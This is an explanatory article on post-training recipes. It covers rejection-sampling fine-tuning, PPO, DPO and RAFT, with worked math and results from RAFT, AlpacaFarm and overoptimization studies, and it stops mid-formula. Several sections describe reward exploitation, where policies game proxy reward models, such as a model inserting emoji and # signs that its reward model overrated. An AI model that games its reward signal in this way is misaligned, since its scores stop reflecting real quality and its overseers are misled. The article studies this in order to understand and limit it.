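# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, PPO and DPO in published post-training recipes

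## What rejection-sampling fine-tuning, PPO and DPO do with sampled answers

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, so it continues text instead of answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Published post-training recipes are similar up to the last step, when the developer has several scored answers from the model to each prompt and has to decide what to train on.

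The usual order of training steps goes back to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the steps and gives approximate sizes for the data. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects good answers to prompts, about 10,000 for InstructGPT, and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. Next, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second network, called the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts. In the last step, the developer trains the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, which took about another 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT.

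Newer recipes use more data and more stages. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used about a million examples for SFT and a million preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected). Its last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts, in which a program checks each answer, for instance against a known solution.

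Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the *policy* and is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen earlier copy, usually the model after SFT. The number of answers that the developer samples for each prompt is $n$, though several papers write $K$ or $N$ instead.

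### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a strength $p$, and the chance that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that accompanies the textbook, derives the loss from there. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the top. For a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ this leaves

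$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Only differences between scores count. Adding ten to every score changes nothing.

In an invented example that serves for all three methods, a user asks why leaves turn yellow in autumn. The developer samples four answers, and a reward model scores each one. Answer A explains that green chlorophyll breaks down, making yellow pigments visible (1.8). Answer B gives the same explanation but digresses about maple syrup (1.5). Answer C states only that the days grow shorter (0.2). Answer D falsely claims that the tree pumps yellow dye into its leaves (−1.1).

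Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply a 57% chance that a labeler prefers A to B and a 95% chance that a labeler prefers A to D. The loss on the comparison between A and D is 0.05 if the labeler picks A and 2.95 if the labeler picks D, so training corrects the reward model most when it gave a low probability to the answer the labeler picked.

### The objective behind all three methods

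A high score is only a proxy for quality. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before the scores become unreliable. They split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized policies against one and scored the results with the other. The two models' scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave clearly higher scores than the held-out model. This is *reward exploitation*, in which the score rises without a matching rise in real quality.

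Developers guard against it by charging the policy for distance from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy assigns more probability to answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, who trained summarization models at OpenAI, gave two reasons for the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). It makes the policy less likely to collapse onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to the texts used to train the reward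 model.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, treat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, DPO and fine-tuning on best-of-$n$ answers as attempts at this one problem. It has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the model could write only A, B, C and D, each with probability 25%. At $\beta = 1$ the solution gives A 50%, B 37%, C 10% and D 3%. At $\beta = 0.1$, A alone takes 95%. For a real model $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to compute, so each method has to get near the solution by some other route.

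### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The simplest route is to sample $n$ answers, keep the one with the highest reward and drop the rest:

$$y^\star = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le n} r(x, y_i), \qquad y_1, \dots, y_n \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x).$$

On its own this selection is *best-of-n*. A developer can apply it at the moment a user asks a question, at $n$ times the cost of a single answer, and leave the model unchanged. *Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* goes further and trains the model on the winners with the ordinary SFT loss,

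$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RS}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t}\big),$$

so that it later produces answers of that quality in one try. Lambert puts the usual settings at 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, with a sampling temperature of 0.7 to 1.0. (Temperature controls randomness, and near-identical answers leave little to select from.)

In the example, only A enters the loss, and its tokens become more likely. B, which is nearly as good as A, is treated the same as D, which is false. The probabilities of the three rejected answers also change, because all probabilities must sum to one and B shares much of its wording with A, but no term in the loss controls how they change. The size of the scores doesn't enter the loss either, so raising A's reward from 1.8 to 18 would not change the training example.

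A developer can also rank the answers to all prompts together and keep the top ones, which tilts the data toward easy prompts. Lambert's textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* gives an example with five prompts, in which one contributes two answers and another contributes none. The chapter also recommends training a second copy of the model on randomly picked answers as a control, which takes little extra work. If the model trained on the selected answers does no better than this copy, the reward model has contributed no useful signal on those prompts.

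Rejection-sampling fine-tuning takes its name loosely from statistics. Most recipes keep only the highest-reward answer, whereas statistical rejection sampling draws from a distribution that is easy to sample and accepts each draw with a probability chosen so that the accepted draws follow a harder one. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces the statistical method to John von Neumann in 1951. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) applies it to language models. Its algorithm accepts an answer with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates. At $\beta = 1$, it always accepts A, and it accepts B 74% of the time, C 20% and D about 5%.

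### PPO

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a general reinforcement learning algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2017. It trains on every answer it samples, good or bad. A training step begins with fresh answers from the current policy. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the KL charge comes off the score, as in the reward that Stiennon and colleagues used:

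$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Another network, the *critic* or value function, takes in the prompt and the answer so far and forecasts the final reward. The difference between the reward that arrives and the forecast is the *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$ of the token at position $t$. (Real implementations smooth this difference across tokens; the plain version is enough here.) Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of that token under the policy as it is now, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled the answer. PPO then minimizes

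$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

and trains the critic at the same time to shrink the squared error of its forecasts.

Suppose the critic predicts 0.6 for the question about leaves, which is the average of the four rewards. At the first update the policy still equals the reference, so the KL penalty is zero and the advantages are +1.2 for A, +0.9 for B, −0.4 for C and −1.7 for D. PPO makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely, and it pushes hardest on D. The clip limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. With a typical $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a token in A stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in D once its probability has fallen by 20%. After a few updates the developer discards the four answers and samples new ones.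 Because the clip applies to each batch separately, the policy can still drift from the reference over many batches, and the KL penalty limits that drift.

PPO uses all four scores, but the update also depends on the critic's forecast. If the forecast were 2.0, all four advantages would be negative and PPO would make even A less likely. PPO also doesn't compare the four answers directly, so A's advantage would be the same if it were the only sample. Because the size of the reward directly affects the update, a reward model that overrates a stylistic trick by three points reinforces it more strongly than one that overrates it by half a point.

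Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own full network, which began as a copy of the reward model. An ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one part of a recipe to measure its effect, supported the separation, without which updates to the critic damaged the policy early in training. This form of PPO uses four networks at once. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has no critic. It takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward of the answers to the same prompt, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, which in the example gives A +1.04, B +0.78, C −0.35 and D −1.48.

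PPO and GRPO are *online* methods because they keep sampling answers from the policy as it changes. Their data are *on-policy* or very nearly so, meaning that the answers come from the model being trained. *Offline* training uses a fixed dataset, whose answers may be *off-policy*, meaning that they come from an older or different model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has elements of both, since the developer samples answers from the current model and then trains on the best ones as a fixed dataset.

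### DPO

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, dispenses with the reinforcement learning altogether. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps. Start from the exact solution $\pi^*$ above and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$, the one that nobody can compute, cancels. With the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is a loss on preference pairs:

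$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the reward-model loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results similar to or better than PPO's with almost no tuning.

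The original form of DPO needs no reward model, because people supply the pairs. Many later recipes use one to choose the pairs. With the four answers about leaves, a natural pair is A as chosen and D as rejected. Training raises A relative to D and doesn't use B or C. The scores are used only to pick the pair, so A against D, with a score gap of 2.9, gives the same starting loss (0.69, the logarithm of 2) as A against B, with a gap of 0.3. Training on the second pair would therefore push the model away from B, which is a good answer, as strongly as the first pair pushes it away from D, which is false.

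The DPO loss also constrains only the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Let $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose the log-probability of A falls by 1 while that of D falls by 5. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.51 even though A, the good answer, has become less likely. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning cannot lower its loss this way, because its loss depends only on the log-probability of the winning answer.

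| Answer | Reward | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | PPO, critic forecast 0.6 | DPO on the pair A, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | More likely | More likely (+1.2) | Up relative to D |
| B | 1.5 | Unused | More likely (+0.9) | Unused |
| C | 0.2 | Unused | Less likely (−0.4) | Unused |
| D | −1.1 | Unused | Less likely (−1.7) | Down relative to A |

### How far best-of-n can move the model

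PPO and DPO have an explicit $\beta$ that ties the policy to the reference. The rejection-sampling loss has no such term, but selecting from a few samples also limits how far the distribution of answers can shift from the starting model's. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, derives the exact distribution of best-of-$n$ answers. Selection multiplies each answer's starting probability by at most $n$, so best-of-4 can make a good answer at most four times as likely. An answer that the starting model never writes still has zero probability after selection.

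The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners, so it cannot exceed $\log n$. A closer figure takes two more steps. Assume that the model practically never writes the same answer twice, and let $q$ be the share of its answers that score below a given one. The factor for that answer is then $n q^{n-1}$. Over the winners, $\log q$ averages $-1/n$, which gives

$$\log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

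For $n = 4$ this comes to 1.386 − 0.750 = 0.64, and for $n = 30$ it is 3.401 − 0.967 = 2.43. Sampling 7.5 times as many answers therefore produces less than four times as much movement, and even $n = 1000$ reaches only 5.9.

Stiennon and colleagues used the expression in 2020 as the exact divergence, and others followed them. Beirami and colleagues later proved that it is an upper bound. The true value can be far lower. For a model with two equally likely outputs, it is at most $\log 2$, about 0.69, for any $n$. In the example, if the model could write only A to D with equal probability, best-of-4 would return A 68% of the time, B 25%, C 6% and D 0.4%, for a divergence of 0.59 against the bound of 0.64. The bound is close to the true value when no single answer is likely to appear twice among the $n$ samples, as is normal with long answers. Beirami and colleagues also showed that, as scored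 by the reward model, a best-of-$n$ answer beats a fresh answer from the starting model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 80% for $n = 4$ and 97% for $n = 30$.

So $n$, like $\beta$, sets the trade-off between raising reward and staying close to the original model. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-$n$ exactly solves the KL-regularized problem with $\beta = 1/(n-1)$ if the reward is the logarithm of an answer's rank among the model's possible answers (with a small correction for repeats) instead of its raw score. They conjecture that using ranks makes the method harder to exploit than using raw scores would. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at equal average reward, human labelers judged summaries from best-of-$n$ and PPO about equally good, but the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point.

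All of this describes the answers in the training set. The fine-tuned network only approximates their distribution, and many passes over the same few winners could push it past the bound. It can also fall short. Sessa and colleagues trained a summarization model toward best-of-8. Training with only the SFT loss on the winners raised the reward ranking of its summaries less than combining that loss with a reinforcement learning term.

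The limit holds for one pass of sampling and training. In the next pass, the developer samples from the improved model, and the factor of $n$ applies again to probabilities that have already risen. Sessa and colleagues point out that applying best-of-$n$ twice equals best-of-$n^2$ from the original model, and applying it $M$ times equals best-of-$n^M$. Three passes with four answers each therefore match best-of-64 and raise the bound from 0.64 to 3.17, using 12 samples per prompt instead of 64. This assumes that each fine-tuning step reproduces its target perfectly and that the reward model stays the same. In practice, a *round* often also includes new comparisons and an updated reward model, so the ranking changes too. Repetition also gradually removes the protection against reward exploitation that a small $n$ gave, because a very large effective $n$ over-optimizes the reward model just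 as reinforcement learning can.

### Early uses of best-of-n

The best-known early comparison of best-of-$n$ with reinforcement learning comes from *WebGPT* (2021), in which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. They first trained the model to imitate people using the browser. Starting from that imitation model, they separately tried PPO and best-of-64 at answer time, both with the same reward model. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's answers in 68% of comparisons, and the PPO model's answers in 58%. Applying best-of-$n$ to the PPO model added little to best-of-$n$ alone.

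Both percentages compare a method with the same baseline, but the comparison was uneven because best-of-$n$ had 64 attempts at every question. Nakano and colleagues list this first among their possible explanations for the result. With 64 attempts, the model can also visit many more websites and choose with hindsight. Their reward model was trained mainly on answers from the imitation model and its best-of-$n$ selections, so it may have been easier for PPO to exploit. PPO also needed its settings tuned, and best-of-$n$ did not. They add that careful tuning of the imitation model had already closed much of the gap they first saw between it and the PPO model. The experiment is good evidence that choosing the best of many answers is a strong way to use a reward model, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on the chosen answers would keep the advantage with only one attempt.

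In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used best-of-$n$ to collect one of their three batches of human comparisons, with an early reward model selecting the answers that people compared. They fine-tuned purely by reinforcement learning. Lambert counts both papers among the prominent works that use rejection sampling, which is fair for the selection step, but neither team fine-tuned on the selected answers. He calls rejection sampling one of the "most widely used yet least documented" methods in the field, with no standard implementation and no agreed explanation of why it works so well. He adds in his lecture that nobody has published a fully open reproduction. The first systematic treatment of fine-tuning on the selected answers came in 2023, with a method called RAFT.

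## The case for fine-tuning on the best sample instead of reinforcement learning: RAFT

RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, makes best-of-$n$ selection into a complete training method. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, proposed it as a replacement for PPO in the last step of post-training. The method repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts (2,048 in the language experiments) and sample $n$ answers to each from the current model.
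2. Score the answers with the reward model and keep the best one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current model on the winners with the SFT loss, for two passes over the data.

The fine-tuned model then writes the answers for the next batch, and the loop continues until the average reward levels off.

The argument for repeating the loop comes from offline reinforcement learning theory. A policy trained on a fixed dataset can match the best possible policy only if the dataset covers what that policy would produce. This is infeasible for language because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Sampling from the model as it improves moves the dataset toward better answers. Raising $n$ is a weak substitute for repeating the loop. Dong and colleagues show that, for rewards bounded by $B$, the average reward of best-of-$n$ exceeds that of a single sample by at most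 $\sqrt{(B^2/2)\log n}$. Going from 8 answers to 32 quadruples the sampling but raises this limit by only 29%.

### Reasons for leaving PPO

The most practical reason to choose RAFT over PPO was that it needs less memory. PPO usually holds all four of its networks in memory at once. RAFT samples, scores and trains in separate stages, one after another, so it can load one model at a time. A developer with enough hardware for SFT therefore has enough for RAFT. Separating the stages also lets the developer speed up sampling with any available technique, or take answers from another model.

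RAFT has few settings: the batch size, $n$, the sampling temperature and, optionally, a coefficient for a KL penalty. The PPO configuration in the same paper adds a clip range, a discount factor and a smoothing parameter for the advantages. Dong and colleagues considered PPO less stable than supervised training because it learns by trial and error.

RAFT uses only the ranking of the answers, not the size of their rewards, so its developers expected it to handle errors in the scores better than PPO. To test this, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every reward. In two further versions, they also shifted the rewards of a random fifth of the prompts or answers. RAFT's learning curves stayed close to those of the run without noise, while PPO learned more slowly and reached a lower true reward. The test put PPO at some disadvantage, because the team left out the step that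 recenters rewards around zero. That step usually stabilizes PPO, and they had used it in their main experiment.

Finally, a developer can read RAFT's training data before using it. In an early version of the experiment, the reward model wrongly gave higher scores to answers with emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon inserted both at random in its text. The team noticed the problem when the diversity of the selected answers suddenly dropped. They cleaned or deleted the affected answers and continued training. A PPO developer can also read samples during training, but RAFT has a natural point to stop and remove bad ones.

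### The experiment on LLaMA-7B

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on Meta's LLaMA-7B using HH-RLHF, the public dataset of comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. They first fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers from 112,000 comparisons. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model whose rankings matched the human labels on about 75% of held-out comparisons. RAFT and PPO started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same reward model.

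The table gives mean reward on 4,608 held-out prompts and perplexity on held-out chosen answers from HH-RLHF. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probability to a text. The RAFT runs in the table used temperature 1.0.

| Model | Mean reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −0.435 | 4.781 |
| After SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 |
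| RAFT, $n = 8$ | 2.143 | 3.921 |
| RAFT, $n = 32$ | 2.294 | 4.031 |

In the main comparison, RAFT reached a reward of 2.294 and PPO reached 2.077. But PPO with the weaker KL penalty matched RAFT's reward when RAFT sampled eight answers per prompt, so much of RAFT's lead came from sampling 32. RAFT had better perplexity than PPO with both 8 and 32 samples.

The team also compared answers to 100 random prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, and seven people judged the pairs without knowing which model had written which answer. Against PPO with the stronger penalty, RAFT with $n = 32$ won 65 to 32 according to GPT-4 and 66 to 14 according to the people. Against PPO with the weaker penalty, RAFT won 69 to 28 according to GPT-4, but only 44 to 32, with 24 ties, according to the people. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in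 five, so the human evidence for RAFT is weak against this PPO model, though strong against the other.

### Which settings mattered

At a temperature of 0.85, RAFT reached a reward of 2.180 with 8 answers per prompt, 2.251 with 16 and 2.329 with 32. Each doubling raised the reward by between 0.07 and 0.08 but required twice as much sampling per round. Perplexity was 3.953 in all three runs.

Temperature had a smaller effect on reward. With eight answers, raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the final reward from 2.198 to 2.143 but made the answers more varied. Dong and colleagues recommend the highest temperature at which the model still writes sensibly, with a larger $n$ to make up for the lost reward. They warn that above 1.0, LLaMA-7B may produce strange symbols that destabilize training.

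RAFT did not need a KL penalty, by the measures in this experiment. The team subtracted the penalty from each answer's reward before ranking, as PPO does before updating. A coefficient of 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point but lowered the reward from 2.143 to 2.029, and perplexity did not improve. In contrast, PPO's perplexity rose from 4.156 to 4.469 when the team halved the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.05. Leaving out the penalty also saves RAFT some computation, because it removes the need to calculate each answer's probability under two models.

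On eight A40 GPUs, RAFT took 5 hours with 8 answers per prompt, 6.05 hours with 16 and 7.05 hours with 32. Quadrupling the number of answers added only 41% to the time, partly because the runs with 16 or 32 answers converged in 10 to 12 rounds, while the run with 8 took 15 to 18. The fastest PPO configuration took about 8.7 hours.

A last experiment used RAFT to train one model on another's answers. GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is smaller and weaker than LLaMA-7B, started at a reward of −1.23. RAFT on its own samples raised the reward to 0.210, and training on the best samples from LLaMA-7B's RAFT run raised it to 0.739. A developer who releases several sizes of a model could therefore sample from the largest and train them all on the best answers. However, the gain is little evidence about RAFT as an alternative to reinforcement learning, because training on a stronger model's best answers is a form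 of distillation.

### How fair the comparison with PPO was

RAFT updated all the weights of LLaMA-7B. PPO ran out of memory when the team tried the same, so they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They also had to use a small reward model, which predicted human choices with 76% accuracy, because PPO could not fit the 13-billion-parameter version on the same machine. RAFT could have used that larger model, which was 82% accurate. The comparison fairly shows what a small laboratory can do with eight A40s, and the memory failures support RAFT's main practical claim. But the results reflect the difference between full training and LoRA as well as the difference between the two algorithms.

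RAFT also sampled up to 32 answers per prompt, while PPO sampled one. For PPO, the team tried three KL coefficients and two learning rates and kept most other settings at the defaults of a public software package. They limited all answers to 128 tokens, which cut off some of the published examples mid-sentence. The results may therefore not carry over to long explanations or code.

Dong and colleagues concede that RAFT may not beat PPO when a developer wants only a slight change to the model, because the first round of fine-tuning changes the model considerably. At equal perplexity, RAFT had the higher reward only once the reward passed about 1.85, well above the starting value of 0.772.

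Length may also explain the judges' preference. According to the paper, RAFT's answers were 22% longer on average than those of PPO with the stronger penalty. GPT-4 was told to ignore length, but judges often favor longer answers despite such instructions.

### A contrary result from AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) introduced a test bed for comparing training methods, with both simulated and human judges. Its developers also started from LLaMA-7B, which they fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. They then trained a reward model on comparisons collected for another 10,000 instructions. They compared PPO with best-of-$n$ at answer time and with fine-tuning on best-of-$n$ answers, which they called *expert iteration*. The table gives the share of 805 test instructions on which judges preferred each model's answer to that of OpenAI's Davinci003, with standard errors just under two percentage points.

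| Method | Human judges | Simulated judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| Best-of-1024 at answer time | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| SFT starting model | 44.3% | 36.7% |

In the human evaluation, expert iteration gained 1.4 points over the starting model, which is within the margin of error, and PPO gained almost 11. *AlpacaFarm* also tested DPO with simulated judges, and DPO tied with PPO at 46.8%.

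The result is weaker evidence against RAFT than it looks, because expert iteration ran for only one round. RAFT needed at least ten rounds to converge, and the RAFT paper expected most of the benefit to come from repetition. Still, if fine-tuning taught the model to imitate the best-of-$n$ answers well, one round should have captured most of the gain from best-of-$n$ sampling. AlpacaFarm found that expert iteration worked best with 16 answers per prompt. Choosing the best of 16 at answer time gave a human win rate of 51%, about five points higher than that of the model trained on such answers.

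RAFT's own figures show the same gap. Before training, the best of 8 answers from the SFT model at temperature 1.0 had an average reward of 2.48, and the best of 32 had 3.43. After all its rounds, RAFT reached 2.143 and 2.294, respectively, with one answer per prompt. The model never reached its first target, although repeated selection should in theory have carried it far beyond that. In these results, a model trained on the chosen answers kept part of their advantage when it had only one attempt, which partly answers a question WebGPT left open in 2021.

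Length complicates this comparison as well. When trained on human preferences, the best PPO model in AlpacaFarm wrote answers averaging 683 characters, compared with 458 for expert iteration and 278 for the SFT model. The human judges preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. In both studies the winning method also wrote the longer answers, so neither result cleanly separates the effect of better content from that of length.

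The two studies differ on which method is faster because they stopped training at different points. PPO's performance in AlpacaFarm peaked after 40 to 80 steps, which took less than two hours on eight A100 processors. Expert iteration needed about four hours to sample 16 answers to each of 20,000 instructions, and up to another hour to train. Dong and colleagues ran both methods until the reward converged. PPO may therefore take less time than RAFT if it is stopped at its peak, though finding the peak requires evaluating the model during training.

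### Forgetting

The RAFT paper measured perplexity on chosen answers from HH-RLHF, the kind of text on which SFT had just trained the model. Perplexity stayed steady under RAFT, which suggests that the method did little harm on such text, but this test cannot show whether the model lost skill in, say, translation.

Six of RAFT's ten authors also worked on *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which tested for such losses in OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The "alignment tax" is the loss of abilities gained in pretraining when a model is trained on human preferences. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on conversations, then ran rejection sampling on HH-RLHF with 32 answers per prompt and 2,048 prompts per round. During training, they tested it on common-sense questions, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

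As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation fell steadily, while common-sense performance improved at first and then fell. So RAFT's method did cause forgetting in these experiments, which were run by many of the same people who worked on RAFT. Lin and colleagues also found that DPO caused less forgetting, in line with earlier work.

The team then found that stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, keeping the outputs close to the old model's, and training with LoRA all reduced the losses but also lowered the reward. Dong and colleagues had used LoRA only for PPO in the original comparison, so it may have held down PPO's reward while protecting abilities that nobody measured.

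Simply averaging the model's weights from before and after training gave the best trade-off. With PPO, a larger KL penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging worked much better. The team also mixed pretraining text into rejection sampling, using up to four times as much of it as preference-training data. This worked better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Even the largest amount of text, about 400 million tokens, was only 0.03% of the pretraining data, so it probably included few examples of many skills.

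Averaging different parts of the network in different proportions gave further gains. Lin and colleagues applied this version to Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO. Its win rate in a GPT-4 evaluation rose from 8.10% to 9.32%, and its reading-comprehension score rose from 37.47 to 38.93. Since averaging works with all three methods, a developer can use it to reduce forgetting without giving up PPO.

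### Reward exploitation

Selecting the best answer carries the same risk as reinforcement learning, because the highest-scoring answer may be the one whose quality the reward model most overestimates. Measuring this with people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimized against a proxy, using either best-of-$n$ at answer time or PPO, and checked the results with the gold model.

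Let $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method and each reward model. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) In both formulas $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-$n$ peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and the reinforcement learning peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

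PPO moved much further from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-$n$ did for the same gain or loss in gold score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two, since a policy can change in many ways unrelated to reward. The methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy score. PPO needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same early gain in gold score, but then reached a higher peak gold score. Adding an explicit KL penalty did not improve the gold score that PPO reached at a given KL divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping, though the team cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their settings.

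These experiments used best-of-$n$ to pick answers, without training on them. Dong and colleagues ran a smaller test of the full RAFT method, with 16 answers per prompt. They used their 3-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained against two weaker proxy models. Under both RAFT and PPO, the gold reward rose and then fell. With the weakest proxy, which had 124 million parameters, RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO but then lost a large part of the gain. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, RAFT's peak was only slightly higher than PPO's, and the gold reward fell less under both methods. It usually began to fall when the proxy reward flattened out, and Dong and colleagues advise stopping there. Their main experiment had run until the reward converged, the point at which this smaller test suggests the gold reward starts to fall.

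AlpacaFarm found the same pattern with human preferences. Win rates rose and then fell as PPO trained for longer or best-of-$n$ chose from more answers. Expert iteration leveled off but did not fall with up to 128 answers per prompt, perhaps because it never raised the reward far enough to cause a decline. When a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt supplied the preferences, performance did not decline, and best-of-1024 did much better than PPO, the opposite of their ranking with human preferences. The simulated judges reproduced the human pattern only after the developers flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A comparison of methods on clean synthetic labels can therefore give the wrong ranking for noisy human labels.

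Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO-type methods follow the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in win rate.

Later work has focused more on the reward model than on the choice of optimizer. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model against best-of-$n$ sampling. At each step, they took the answers that the current reward model scored highest and lowered their scores relative to ordinary answers, while requiring the model to keep predicting the human comparisons. On a summarization task, this raised the win rate of best-of-$n$ against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%.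 PPO also performed well with the new reward model and no KL penalty, even though the policy moved far from its starting point. Distance from the reference policy therefore seems to be a rough warning sign of exploitation rather than its cause.

The amount of comparison data also limits how far either approach can go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the expected gain in true reward is at most

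$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

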